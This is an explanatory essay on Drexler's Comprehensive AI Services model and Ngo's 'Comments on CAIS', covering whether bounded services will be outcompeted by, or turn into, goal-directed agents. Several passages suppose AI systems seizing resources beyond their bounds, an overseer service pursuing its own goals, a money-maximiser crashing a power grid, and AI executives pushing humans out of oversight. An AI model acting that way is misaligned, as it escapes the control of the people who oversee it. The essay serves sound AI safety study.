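# Richard Ngo's "Comments on CAIS" and whether AI services turn into agents

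## Drexler's model of general intelligence as a collection of services

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS, unrelated to the Center for AI Safety) is Eric Drexler's model of how machines could reach general intelligence. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler argued that general intelligence would arrive as a growing collection of AI systems that each perform limited tasks, rather than as a single agent with its own goals. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who later worked at OpenAI, replied on 12 January 2019 in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, better known by its forum title, *Comments on CAIS*. Ngo argued that unified agents would outcompete such a collection, and that the collection would in any case come to behave much like an agent.

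Drexler was arguing against an older picture of advanced AI. In the 1960s I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later work on AI risk, notably Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), explored at length the case in which one system redesigns itself, gains enormous power and pursues some goal in the world. Drexler accepts that the explosion could happen, and quickly, but disputes that a self-improving agent is a natural part of it. Ngo noticed a parallel with Drexler's earlier work in nanotechnology, where Drexler had promoted atomically precise manufacturing instead of self-replicating nanomachines.

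### Services, agents and goals

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as an AI system that does a particular task and delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. Internet search and speech recognition are examples. The client may be a person or another program, so services can use other services.

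Some services are agents. In his London talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) was inclined to call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals, does some planning, and interacts with the world. A self-driving car meets these criteria. Drexler contrasts services with a more specific kind of agent, which he calls an "AGI agent" (AGI stands for "artificial general intelligence"). This is a single, unified system that can do nearly all cognitive tasks and acts to achieve goals of its own. In the classic version, it also rewrites itself.

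Theorists often model such an agent as a utility maximiser. It assigns a number u(x), the utility, to every possible outcome x, and chooses the action a that maximises the expected utility, Σ P(x | a) u(x). The formula doesn't specify what u covers. It could be only the quality of one translated sentence, in which case nothing that happens afterwards counts. It could also be the value of a company for as long as the company exists, which makes the goal open-ended, meaning that it has no limit in time, scope or resources. Ngo uses "myopic" for systems whose goals cover only performance on the present task or episode.

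The difference matters because of what Bostrom called instrumental convergence: a wide range of final goals give an agent reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Drexler replies that this range, though wide, includes only goals of indefinite scope and duration. A system with a sentence to translate gains nothing by surviving until next year. But to be safe, a goal must be bounded in time and resources as well as in subject. Around 1990 Marvin Minsky, who had chaired Drexler's doctoral committee, remarked to him that converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery could serve even the goal of playing the best possible game of chess.

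### How automated research yields new services

Drexler starts from research and development, the process that produces AI systems. In his slides of 3 January 2019, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he describes research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate". He argues that if advances in AI will make it possible to automate every human task, bit by bit, they will also make it possible to automate all of AI research, because the parts that people still do are human tasks.

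Some of this had begun by 2017. Researchers were using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its successes, to discover better neural network designs and better rules for training them. People still had to define the search space, and Drexler expected human insight to remain necessary for some time. But he argued that even narrow automation speeds up the testing of human ideas, which in turn speeds up further automation.

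In Drexler's model, basic research produces components, such as algorithms and training methods. Developers, at first human and then increasingly automated, assemble the components into a system for a particular task, then train and test it. They deploy it as a service, and its successes and failures provide data for the next version. Better components also improve the tools used for basic research, which then produces still better components. This loop can become very fast without any system having to modify itself, much as machine tools improved without rebuilding themselves. One system builds another, a third may test the result, and the technology as a whole improves.

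Drexler thinks people miss this because they confuse two meanings of intelligence. We call a child intelligent for being able to learn, and an expert intelligent for being able to perform. Humans learn and perform together, but software developers routinely separate the two. Reward signals shape a system during training and play no role when the trained system runs, so each released version can be fixed. Shah objected that the usual worry concerns systems that go on learning or planning while in use, and that a trained system with access to an external memory might do that even if its training had stopped.

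There is also a commercial case against self-modification. A fleet of N self-driving cars gathers experience N times as fast as one car, and a developer who pools that experience can spread the cost of training over the whole fleet and test each upgrade before releasing it. A car that learned only from its own trips could not compete with cars upgraded this way.

In Drexler's model, a system able to improve itself into a superintelligence must first be good at developing AI. Its makers would have that skill available before the dangerous general competence appeared, and they would naturally use it to speed up their ordinary research. Building a self-improving agent would therefore not be the most direct route to superintelligence.

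### Why the collection is comprehensive

Drexler argues that making a new tool is also a task, so there can be a service for it. That service could fill the gaps that a set of specialised tools, however large, would seem to leave.

Suppose a hospital wants a system to schedule its supply robots and no such system exists. The hospital describes its need to a service-building service, which asks for clarification and suggests some designs. The service may connect existing services for vision and route planning, or train something new. It then tests the result, hands it over, and monitors its performance. Each step is a bounded task that narrower services can carry out. If the service-building service needs improving, other development services do that, an apparent regress that Drexler describes as "loopy, not infinite".

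The collection can therefore extend itself to any task that somebody wants done, though no member of it can do everything. In this sense, according to the slides, the "C" in CAIS serves the same purpose as the "G" in AGI. The collection approaches being "comprehensive" as a limit, and Drexler told his London audience that the word was rather like "infinite".

In Drexler's model, people stay involved, but not at every step. A system has a human in the loop if a person must make or approve its decisions before it acts on them. Drexler thinks basic research can do without this, because its products are algorithms and components that need not interact with the outside world; people can set its aims and monitor it from outside the loop without slowing it down. In applications, finding out what the client wants, and whether the client got it, is part of making the product, so he sees human guidance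 there as a source of value rather than a hindrance. Ngo's second criticism concerns whether competition would let humans stay in the loop.

### Translation as the model case

Drexler's favourite example is machine translation, because it separates how much a system knows from what it tries to do. Translating chemistry books well requires an understanding of chemistry, and translating novels requires knowledge of human motives, history and cultural references. There is no obvious point at which more knowledge stops helping, so developers have a strong incentive to build translation systems with superhuman knowledge of the world.

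The trend was visible when he wrote. Google had trained its neural translation system on tens of millions of sentence pairs. A multilingual version handled twelve language pairs with 278 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), no more than a single-pair model used. Researchers found that sentences with the same meaning clustered together inside the model regardless of language, which suggests that it had learned something about meaning, not just word order.

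Greater intelligence improves the translations but doesn't extend the translator's task. In programmers' notation, the translator is a function of type string → string, meaning that it takes in text, returns text and is then finished. Drexler thinks such a system could operate at a superintelligent level with general knowledge of the world and still not be an agent. The training data, the measure of success and the limits on computing kept it within its task, so nobody had to write a formal definition of translation. Building a better translator is also a task with a budget and an end.

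The translation example shows that a system with broad knowledge can perform a bounded task, but not that most valuable work is like translation. Drexler leaves open how wide a range of tasks would naturally be bounded in this way. He also says that the same understanding of the world could create enormous risks if autonomous corporations applied it to unconstrained profit maximisation.

### Why the whole need not be an agent

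Drexler gives several reasons against treating thousands of bounded services, working together at a superhuman level, as one very powerful agent.

Drexler argues that strong optimisation for a bounded task makes an AI system safer, although AI safety researchers have often treated strong optimisation as a source of danger. Engineers who optimise a vehicle for one job strip out what the job does not need, so a race car cannot carry a load of passengers. Similarly, if computing costs money, training a translation system harder should remove any capacity for plotting, because plotting uses computation without improving the translations. For this argument to hold, Drexler says, the objective must be limited in space, time and scope, and must penalise the system for the resources it uses and for its side effects. He calls these conditions natural for AI services, but somebody still has to choose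 them.

His next reason concerns combining the parts. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a basic result in decision theory, shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. People sometimes take this to mean that any sufficiently rational system is a utility maximiser in the worrying sense. Drexler replies that a system can meet the conditions trivially. A system that does nothing meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because it makes no second choice that could contradict the first.

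More importantly, the theorem applies to a single agent, and a group of consistent agents need not be consistent itself. In an example from voting theory, one service prefers design A to B to C, a second prefers B to C to A, and a third prefers C to A to B. Each ranking is consistent, but if the group decides by majority, it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A utility function for the group would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. Game theory also has cases where rational agents settle on an outcome that they all like less than another available one.

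Drexler considers such discord useful. A client can set one service to propose plans and another to find fault with them, and can consult the critic without going through the proposer. Modelling the pair as one agent leaves out the client's direct channel to the critic. On this argument, a system of services need not be a utility maximiser, though it could still be one. Drexler acknowledges that, because services can be fully general, people could combine them into something that behaves exactly like a unified agent.

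Drexler argues that people would have little economic reason to build a unified agent, and much of his dispute with Ngo depends on this claim. People value AI for the tasks it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single task requires every competence at once. Meeting a general demand for AI requires the ability to add competences as needs arise, which the service-building service already provides. A unified agent would combine the same functions in an opaque system, making it harder to test the parts or set them against one another. It would also be harder and more dangerous to build, and he sees no compelling benefit in doing so.

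The obvious challenge to Drexler's model is end-to-end training, in which developers train one system on a whole task so that it learns its own internal steps instead of using steps designed by people. Drexler regards this as a good way to build particular services but doubts that it would produce the best system for everything, which is where Ngo's first objection begins.

### What Drexler concedes

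The slides call the framework "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and the prescriptive part matters when Drexler discusses what could go wrong. He thinks it likely that AGI, in the form of a unified agent, will be realised "unless actively prevented". Advanced services would make such an agent easier to build, since a collection of services that can develop any AI system can develop that one too. Many people also want to build one out of curiosity and ambition, which have little to do with economic need. Drexler hopes that by then the world would have superintelligent services to help it understand and control the agent.

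Drexler also writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. This is a substantial admission, because his model is built on the contrast between them. It means that a developer could move from one to the other in small steps, adding a little more planning or a longer time horizon, without crossing an obvious threshold. Drexler also warns that services coupled together might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody designed, and he notes that evolution produced powerful agents from simpler ancestors. He asks for further study of the conditions under which this could happen, including study by the agent-centred methods that the rest of his report tries to make less central.

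Some people will openly want an open-ended agent. Drexler considers it possible, perhaps likely, that someone will build a "money-maximizer", and he admits that this presents particularly difficult problems. His example is a reinforcement learning system with full access to the internet, including other AI services, and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. Such a system might bet that a company's shares will fall, and then crash a power grid to make sure they do.

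## Ngo's first route: unified agents outcompete services

Ngo accepts much of Drexler's account of the near future. In *Comments on CAIS* he is sympathetic to the claim that services will replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, might keep succeeding wherever data is plentiful without learning to reason in general ways. A system could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, yet not understand the law as they do. If this happened across most professions, society would change enormously before AI became dangerous in the way safety researchers usually discuss.

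In his first version of this concession, Ngo predicted services that would be limited but superhuman in many ways. A reader asked whether that had already been true since computers beat people at arithmetic, and Ngo agreed that the claim was too vague and rewrote it. The new version could turn out false, because doing human jobs well might require abilities close to general intelligence. Ngo guessed that jobs would not require them, because he expected automation to need mostly more data and engineering, and general intelligence to need new algorithms.

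The post then makes three claims, each of which could be true even if the one before it is false. The first strongly superhuman system will probably be a unified agent with open-ended goals. If it is a collection of services instead, the collection will behave much more like such an agent than Drexler thinks. Even if Drexler is right on both points, technical researchers should still concentrate on agents.

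### Services that are both powerful and bounded

Ngo sums up his objections as a dilemma. More powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Drexler's translator seems to avoid this problem, because it does its task very well but can do little else. Ngo accepts that developers can train many services to be naturally bounded and myopic, so the dispute is about how many services can be both powerful and limited in this way.

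Whether a bounded service is safe depends partly on the kind of bound. Ngo asked Shah about a service with a bounded utility function that discovers it could seize far more resources to fulfil it. The service would be failing to maximise its utility if it left them alone, but taking them would be unsafe and would mean it was no longer using bounded resources. Shah answered that it would take them. He hoped the opportunity would not arise, because the service would count only what happened before some time T and could not seize and use a great deal by then.

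This is convincing for a translator with a few seconds per sentence, but much less so for a service with a year to design a drug. A faster system can also do more in the same time, so the same T gives less protection as capability grows. This objection is a narrower version of the first half of Ngo's dilemma, and I think it is more defensible.

The other half concerns whether developers can break valuable tasks that are unlike translation into pieces that are like it. Ngo and Shah agreed that much of their disagreement was about this question.

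### When the thesis would be empty

One could reduce Ngo's criticism to the charge that CAIS is either trivially true or implausible. Ngo did not write this, and his post is less harsh, but the charge points to a real difficulty.

Drexler holds that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could provide services beyond the scope of CAIS has either misunderstood the model or rejected it. His comprehensive services include useful agents that are artificial, intelligent and general. But if everything useful an AI system could do is a service, no future system could be a counterexample, and we can't use the thesis to predict anything. Ngo argues that if "service" meant any useful computation, each lobe of the human brain would be a service, and the combination would be unsafe in all the standard ways. So in CAIS, each service must perform a specific, known task.

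A later critic of Drexler, identified in that discussion only as "Nate", argued similarly that either the separate services lack the core of intelligence and are irrelevant, or one of them has enough general intelligence that the whole problem of aligning it returns. Drexler thought Nate had confused the features of the services model with something else.

Shah's definition of a service keeps the thesis from being trivially true. It excludes systems with open-ended goals, so Drexler's claim that nobody needs such a system to obtain general capabilities could be false. But the boundary is still unclear. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI safety, complained that "service" covers everything from image classifiers to strategic planners, with no clear line between the later examples and AGI. He thought "AGI" was the clearer term because it meant something that approximates an expected utility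 maximiser. Shah replied that this was vacuous if taken literally. For any behaviour, one can write down a utility function that is highest when the system behaves in exactly that way.

The other half of the reconstruction applies if people must specify what every service does. Ngo calls that requirement "very uncompetitive", which is a criticism of performance, not of the whole model. He thinks CAIS may be a good description of the early steps towards AGI but a worse one of the period that worries him most. He values it mainly as a research agenda.

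### Evolution or engineering as the guide

Ngo's first reason for expecting a unified agent is that humans, the only example of general intelligence so far, are individuals who pursue open-ended goals. Evolution produced them through a vast, semi-random search. If progress in AI also comes mostly from search with a great deal of computing power, rather than from principled design, it may lead to something similar. Ngo adds that humans learned, as a species and as individuals, by interacting with the world in a fairly unconstrained way. At the time, many researchers expected to reach superhuman AI by training reinforcement learning agents in simulated worlds. People could use such an agent to provide services, but it would not be bounded as Drexler's model assumes.

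Shah thought the development of earlier technologies was better evidence than evolution. Ngo answered that no past technology had looked like a unified agent, but none had looked like a distributed system capable of every human task either. Shah called this "reference class tennis", meaning that each side was choosing the comparison that suited it, and agreed to give evolution some weight.

Another commenter replied more usefully, accepting the comparison with evolution and asking what the search selects for. Evolution selected organisms for reproductive success, and the organisms that reproduce best tend to be agents. AI researchers select programs that make money or impress other researchers. If services do this best, the search will produce services. Whether it produces services or agents then depends on what people want from AI, which is where Drexler's economic case begins.

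Drexler also points out that individual humans are not the most capable intelligence we know. By dividing knowledge and labour among specialists, organisations achieve things no individual can. This only slightly weakens Ngo's claim about the "only example", because the specialists in a human organisation are themselves general agents with lives outside their jobs.

### Tasks that do not come apart

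The second and most important of the four arguments concerns task decomposition. Ngo's example is writing his own post. Most of the time, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed through conversation and reading and kept revising as he wrote. This impression also drew on a wide range of background knowledge. He could not see how CAIS would divide the understanding of a high-level idea among several services, or how a single service that understood the idea would work with another that wrote the essay.

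Ngo accepts that advanced AI may have parts, but he objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each part does and how the parts communicate. End-to-end training was already beating other approaches on fairly simple tasks, and learned representations were beating human-designed ones. He says the basic reason is that we aren't smart enough to know how the best cognitive structures work. Shah drew the same lesson from computer vision and language processing, and saw robotics going the same way. He expected a unified agent to outperform CAIS at most tasks once somebody could build one.

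Ngo suspects that the objection also applies, though less strongly, to Paul Christiano's proposal of iterated distillation and amplification, which trains AI systems by repeatedly splitting hard questions into easier ones. The proposal allows many layers of splitting that nobody understands, as long as people can do the subtasks at the bottom.

Drexler begins his reply by asking what end-to-end training could mean for a fully general system. Training requires inputs, outputs and a measure of success, and it is hard to see which ones would efficiently teach a single system to converse, drive and do AI research. When he wrote, systems had trouble transferring what they had learned even between similar games. A system trained on one task may also fail to learn things that matter for that task. Children chase balls on playgrounds far more often than on roads, so a network that learns about people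 only from traffic may model them badly. Drexler would give the car access to a separate component that had learned about human behaviour in a wider range of settings. The example shows the value of broad training, but a single system trained on both roads and playgrounds would have the same advantage.

In emails that Shah published with his permission, Drexler also rejected the common belief that a unified agent would naturally beat a similar set of services on integration, flexibility or efficiency. He attributed this belief to "an illusion of simplicity". He argued that an agent that could do everything would need the equivalent of every service, including automated AI research, and a way to coordinate them. Putting all this into an opaque box hides the complexity without removing any of it. Drexler does not object to flexible computation itself, which he considers useful for bounded tasks,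 however much knowledge or planning they require.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a unified agent would be easy to build, but a weaker one to Ngo, who can accept that the structure must be complicated and still say that training will find a better structure than people would design.

One of Drexler's own examples helps Ngo's case. A machine translation system from 2017 contained thousands of small networks, called experts, and a managing component that sent each fragment of a sentence to several of them. The experts all had the same architecture but specialised during training in different features of grammar and meaning. Drexler rightly takes this as evidence that intelligent systems naturally divide their labour. But nobody assigned the specialities or knew in advance what they would be, so the experts are parts in the sense that Ngo allows, not in the sense that he thinks CAIS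 needs.

### Training separate services together

The choice between separate services and end-to-end training need not be all or nothing. A commenter on Shah's summary, who used the name jvmncs, imagined a language-modelling service whose output feeds a text classifier, a keyboard's auto-correction and a translator. Each of these could send information about its errors back to the language model, which would then improve the representation that they share. If θ stands for the parameters of the language model, φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ for those of the other services, and ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ for their errors, training would reduce

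ℓ₁(θ, φ₁) + ℓ₂(θ, φ₂) + ℓ₃(θ, φ₃).

Each service keeps its own task, but training adjusts the parameters θ to suit all of them. Developers could train larger or smaller groups of services this way, so systems could range from fully modular to fully end-to-end.

Drexler's model allows for this. He writes that components can be distinct and yet deeply integrated in their algorithms and representations, and that people can know what a component is for without knowing how it works inside. Shah broadly agreed with jvmncs but expected the shared representation to become more specialised to the services using it and harder for people to interpret. Drexler's hopes for safety rest partly on being able to inspect what passes between services, so joint training would recover some of the performance of a unified system but lose some of the transparency that made services attractive.

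### Shared faculties and fast learning

Ngo's third argument applies even if developers can decompose tasks. Humans use most of the same cognitive faculties for most of what they do. If many services need similar faculties, combining those services into one system would probably be more efficient. The system would be even more efficient if it could pick up new tasks as quickly as people do, because nobody would have to retrain it. Researchers call learning how to learn "meta-learning", and Ngo thinks it doesn't fit naturally into CAIS. He thinks a system with this ability would be the sort of AGI that people usually worry about, rather than a service.

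Drexler does give meta-learning a role. He pictures all possible tasks as a space and services as tiles that cover parts of it. Meta-learning can fill a gap between tiles, though this takes some data and computing the first time. The task passes to the broader, more resource-intensive services that do AI research only if meta-learning fails. A system that can match tasks to services fluently has less need for a single model with a very wide scope. Drexler also doubts that tasks overlap much. Knowledge of organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations is largely independent, so different people can learn these subjects in parallel, and he expects the same to hold for machines.

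The amount of overlap is an empirical matter. Another commenter, lemonhope, suggested connecting the internal layers of two networks trained on different tasks, such as playing a Mario game and translating Greek, and seeing how much each used the other's processing. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, concluded that Drexler had neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. This supports Ngo's view on shared faculties. But it doesn't follow that a system with shared faculties must have goals of its own, and Ngo moves rather quickly from one to the other.

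### Whether researchers favour agents

Ngo's fourth and last argument is that humans think in terms of individuals with goals, so researchers will be biased against an approach that doesn't treat AGI as a single goal-directed agent, even if it is equally good.

Shah found this weak. Most of the researchers he knew thought about their systems much more concretely than that, even though they worked on deep reinforcement learning, where one would most expect the bias. Plenty of earlier AI work also had nothing to do with agents, such as expert systems, which apply rules written by people. Ngo replied that the whole field of reinforcement learning was an example of the bias. He said it was hard not to see OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 as a team, as a group of agents with goals.

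Ngo said he would drop the objection if, say, researchers generally considered supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers, to be as serious a route to AGI as reinforcement learning. Shah thought researchers had a good reason not to, since supervised learning limited a system to human performance. If Shah was right, their preference was a judgement about methods and not a bias. But Ngo's condition still makes his argument testable, because researchers' opinions can change.

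### Agents and tools

By 2017 the essayist Gwern had made a more general case that agents would outcompete other AIs, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He was arguing against the proposal to build only "tool AIs", which answer questions and leave all action to people.

Gwern gives two reasons for expecting competition to undo this arrangement. The first is that waiting for humans limits speed. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, making everything else instantaneous can speed it up by a factor of at most 1/h, so a trading system that spends half its time waiting for human decisions can never run more than twice as fast. The second reason, which Gwern considers more important, is that agency makes systems more intelligent, because a system can learn better if it chooses which data to study, how long to compute, and when to consult an outside source. Gwern also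 offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents do at least as well as tools. An agent can do anything a tool can, since it can always decline to act, so its best option is at least as good as the tool's, assuming that the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps.

This objection slightly misses Drexler's position, because CAIS includes agents. Gwern counts a network's selection of which parts of its input to focus on as a form of agency, but translation systems do this without acquiring goals beyond translating the sentence. Shah noted that in a CAIS world some services could improve the cognition of others, which would capture part of the benefit Gwern describes. He still agreed with the conclusion, because he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services wherever possible.

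### How agents might overtake services

Ngo expects only the first half of CAIS to come true. Companies will apply supervised learning in every industry, and reinforcement learning to tasks that are as well defined as games or as cognitively easy as most physical labour. But the services will never become comprehensive, because they won't be able to do the most complex work, such as fundamental research, independently. Research on unified agents will proceed roughly in parallel, and these agents will eventually overtake the services. Shah thought this was a good model, though not clearly better than Drexler's.

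Ngo expects agents to pull ahead of services partly because their long-term goals would lead them to try harder to improve themselves. Services improve only as far as people tell them to, and people are cautious and slow. Shah agreed that this favoured Ngo's view but doubted that the effect was large, because people are not especially cautious about AI components they believe to be harmless and might develop the building blocks of CAIS just as freely.

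Ngo's advice to researchers follows from this forecast, though he is less confident in the advice. He thinks agents are significantly more likely than services to cause an existential catastrophe, and a small proportional cut in a large risk can be worth more than a large proportional cut in a small one. For example, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes 4.5. Shah objected that research that is useful if agents come first is often useless if services do, so researchers have to estimate how likely each outcome is.

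### Integration without long-term goals

Shah's position lies between the other two. He expects modular systems to come first, because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But he agrees with Ngo that integrated systems will then gradually replace them on any particular task, once there is enough computing power, data and model capacity.

But after corresponding with Drexler, Shah separated two questions that the debate had treated as one. The first is whether systems will be transparent and modular or opaque and well integrated. The second is whether the integrated ones will have the kind of long-term goals that make an AGI agent dangerous. He thought it reasonable to predict that integrated systems would specialise in bounded tasks and not search for long-term plans, but he still worried that training might produce a system with an inner objective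 that nobody had chosen.

I think this distinction exposes a gap in Ngo's first route. His arguments about decomposition and shared faculties are good reasons to expect integration, but a system that translates, drives and writes essays could do each of these as a bounded task. His arguments for expecting open-ended goals are more speculative. They rely on the comparison with humans and on the expectation that researchers will train agents in unconstrained environments. Shah added that existing techniques all produced systems that optimise over a limited time, and that it was unclear how to use them to produce anything else. Wei Dai replied that it was equally unclear how to do many of the things that CAIS requires, and asked why this particular breakthrough should come later than the others.

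In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander described Ngo's position as similar to CAIS, then printed Ngo's correction in *Open Thread 208* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Ngo wrote that Drexler focused mainly on modularity, which Drexler claimed would lead to composite systems that were not dangerously agentic. Ngo instead expected "unified non-modular AGIs". In the same comment, he described non-agentic AI as very good at pattern-matching but lacking a well-developed motivational system. A unified system could also fit that description.

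## Ngo's second route: a system of services becomes an agent

Ngo's second claim in *Comments on CAIS* is that even if Drexler is right that the first superintelligence will be a collection of services, the collection would behave much more like an agent with an open-ended goal than he expects. Ngo thinks this because competition pushes humans out of decision-making and because something has to coordinate the services. Neither reason requires anyone to try to build an agent, so Drexler can't answer them just by showing that agents are poor value for money.

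### How a company loses its chief executive

Ngo's example is a company whose chief executive gets strategic advice from one AI system and has another carry out the decisions. At first the executive improves the results by catching mistakes and adding knowledge that the systems lack. As the systems get better, this helps less, until the executive can't improve either the advice or its execution. Changing a plan then tends to make it worse, and waiting for approval only causes delay. The company no longer has a reason to keep the executive, and rivals that have already dropped theirs will do slightly better.

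With nobody in the middle, the adviser can pass its plans straight to the system that carries them out. Ngo expects the narrow systems to consolidate into one that both makes decisions and acts on them. This system needs a goal, and the company may well tell it to maximise shareholder value. In the textbook account, a share is worth the sum of all the payments D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on that its owner can expect in future years, discounted at some rate r:

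D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

The sum gives distant years less weight, but it includes every future year. Unlike Drexler's translator, a system that maximises this sum therefore has reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources.

According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threat models, which fits his warning about money-maximisers. The dispute is over whether companies would go that far. Efficiency explains why a company would drop an executive who adds nothing, but not why it would give the new system an unlimited goal when it could set a budget and a list of targets for the year.

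### The person who checks the advice

Shah accepted that Ngo's argument applied to decisions that need a quick response, as in surgery or combat. For strategic decisions, he weakly expected people to stay involved at least until the world had dealt with problems like cancer, climate change and global poverty. He imagined executives using AI advice as he used Google Maps, following nearly every instruction but checking that the route didn't take him down a closed road. Companies with AI chief executives might outcompete the others, but Shah didn't think this mattered much, because an AI would do most of the thinking in either case and a human check, perhaps with help from other services, wouldn't necessarily slow a company down much.

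But Gwern's argument about waiting for humans implies that a human check takes up a larger share of a project's time as everything else speeds up. One day of review is 1% of a hundred-day project, but half of it once AI has cut the other ninety-nine days to one. Shah's answer is therefore most convincing where physical work limits the speed, as in building a factory, and least convincing in software or finance, where AI can speed up almost everything.

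Ngo replied that a person who only checks is not meaningfully in the loop, because the AI acts on its own while the human stands ready to stop it. The AI has the role that chief executives have now, and the humans have the role of the board of directors.

Ngo considers chief executives the most maximiser-like of humans. They have a clear measure of success, and in pursuing it they can expand into new countries, influence politics and change the lives of millions of employees. Nearly all the work is cognitive, so advising a chief executive is about as hard as doing the job. Chief executives must also handle situations nobody planned for, such as a hurricane hitting a factory. Most have some moral limits, but Ngo says the role has a higher percentage of psychopaths than any other. If an AI did the job well, we might have no idea whether it cared about those limits or was only restrained for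 the moment by public opinion.

Shah answered that we have significant control over today's chief executives, compared with the control people imagine we would have over a superintelligence pursuing a long-term goal. He agreed that an AI chief executive would be risky, but thought this was very different from the fear of a system that literally maximises something. By then he had lost track of which claim they were disagreeing about, and they didn't discuss the example further.

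Shah's reply weakens Ngo's claim, because a very good chief executive is not the unbounded optimiser described in the standard arguments. But it offers limited reassurance, since boards can control executives partly because executives are about as intelligent as directors and need thousands of people to cooperate. A superhuman system that did all the company's work would be far more intelligent than the directors and would need no employees.

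### Drexler's case for keeping strategy in human hands

Drexler does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply to Ngo, but section 27 of his report addresses the same argument. He expects competition to give AI direct control of tactical decisions, such as guiding missiles or trading shares, where a slow response can mean losing. Strategic decisions are less urgent, but they have higher stakes, and it is often unclear what counts as success. Drexler argues that if AI systems can make excellent strategic decisions, they can also suggest excellent options and let people choose.

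People can make the choices without delaying action. American officials have planned and revised their nuclear strategy over decades, yet it provides for a swift counterstrike. People could likewise approve in advance a strategy that lets machines react quickly. In an emergency, they could also scan a list of good options and choose by instinct.

The system that writes the menu doesn't need a utility function over states of the world either. Drexler suggests that it compare options by Pareto criteria, without combining costs, benefits and risks into a single score. If plan A is cheaper and safer than plan B, and no worse in any other way, the system drops B. If A is cheaper but riskier, the system keeps both and leaves the choice to people.

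Drexler concludes that senior decision-makers will keep their authority, because delegating increasingly high-level decisions would bring greater risks and smaller benefits. In section 29 he calls the arguments to the contrary "surprisingly weak", even where security is at stake.

This deals with speed better than with who decides. The chief executive in Ngo's example does not choose to leave. Drexler allows that someone might forcibly dislodge senior decision-makers, perhaps because they had lost the trust of more powerful people. Shareholders might do this to an executive who keeps making the AI's plans worse. They could reserve the strategic choices for themselves, but then, like Ngo's board, they would be choosing among options written by the AI. Drexler argues that developers need not optimise advice for acceptance, but he warns that competition for market share can produce perversely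 seductive systems, much as it produces news that spreads whether or not it is true.

The blogger Peter McCluskey, in *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), considered how much human checking would delay a cure for cancer. An AI working alone might misjudge what people would accept and propose, say, uploading patients' minds to computers. Drexler's approach has people split the task into narrower goals, with a lot of AI help, and reject any goal that is too hard to evaluate. McCluskey guessed that this would delay a cure by between hours and months, which most people would accept in return for less risk. He couldn't think of a realistic case where the delay would create a strong incentive to use an agent, but he found the cancer example "close enough to be unsettling".

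One reader suggested high-speed share trading as an example, since programs there already act faster than people can supervise them. Regulators said such programs contributed to the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden, brief fall in American share prices. But Drexler classes trading as tactical, so the example supports his distinction as much as Ngo's argument.

### The service that coordinates the others

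Ngo's second reason would apply even if companies kept their chief executives. Something must combine the many effective, bounded services to do new tasks, and doing this well takes a broad understanding of the world. Ngo imagines developers training an "overseer service" to choose and combine other services for arbitrary tasks. If the overseer had goals of its own, it could use the same services to achieve them. The better Drexler's model works, the more harm such an overseer could do, because a collection of services that can perform almost any useful task can probably perform many harmful ones.

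Ngo doubts that developers could keep the overseer as myopic as a translator. It would probably need arbitrarily long episodes to carry out complex plans and monitor their progress. An episode is the period of activity over which developers score a system during training, so myopia would offer little protection if an episode lasted ten years.

Shah was not worried by the broad understanding, since Drexler's translator has that too. He agreed that services with long-term goals would be dangerous, but said people could still monitor which services the overseer used for each task and limit the information each service received. His main answer was that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. Ngo had guessed that Drexler would say this, and thought the real disagreement would then be over how competitive such an overseer could be. Shah agreed that decomposability was the crux,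 as it had been for Ngo's first route.

In section 28, Drexler describes how services might divide up biomedical research. Allocating resources and managing projects are separate tasks from running experiments. Some services would assess competing research proposals. Others would describe how each proposal would affect people, or predict what concerns they would have, so that human reviewers could concentrate on the doubtful cases. Laws and institutional rules already require human oversight of much of this work, so Drexler counts it as part of the task. He finds it hard to imagine developers treating all of biomedical research as a single task for one generic system to learn.

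This arrangement may learn too little from long-term results. Suppose one service proposes a ten-year research programme, another scores the proposal, and a third checks progress every month. Each finishes its task quickly. But the scoring service can only rate how promising the programme looks today, and developers may not discover a bad rating for years. They could correct this by training the proposing service on how earlier programmes turned out, but that would reward it for planning over the full ten years. Dividing the work among services keeps planning horizons short only while short-term scores predict long-term success well. Otherwise, developers who train on final results will have an advantage.

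### Connecting a planner to an executor

In the comments on Shah's summary of Drexler's report, Wei Dai asked why someone couldn't simply connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and give the pair access to the internet, where they could call on other services as needed. Dai had looked for Drexler's reasons to think that agents would be harder to build than services, and found only the claim that an agent must integrate its abilities into a single, autonomous, self-modifying whole. He didn't see why this should add much complexity.

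Shah thought that Drexler would not call Dai's system an AGI agent. Nobody has trained it end to end towards one goal, so its goal depends on what the user asks the planner to do. People can read the plan before the system acts on it, or check it with a model that predicts human approval. They could do neither with an opaque agent, which would also resist any attempt to change its goal. Shah admitted that this did not clearly solve any major problem.

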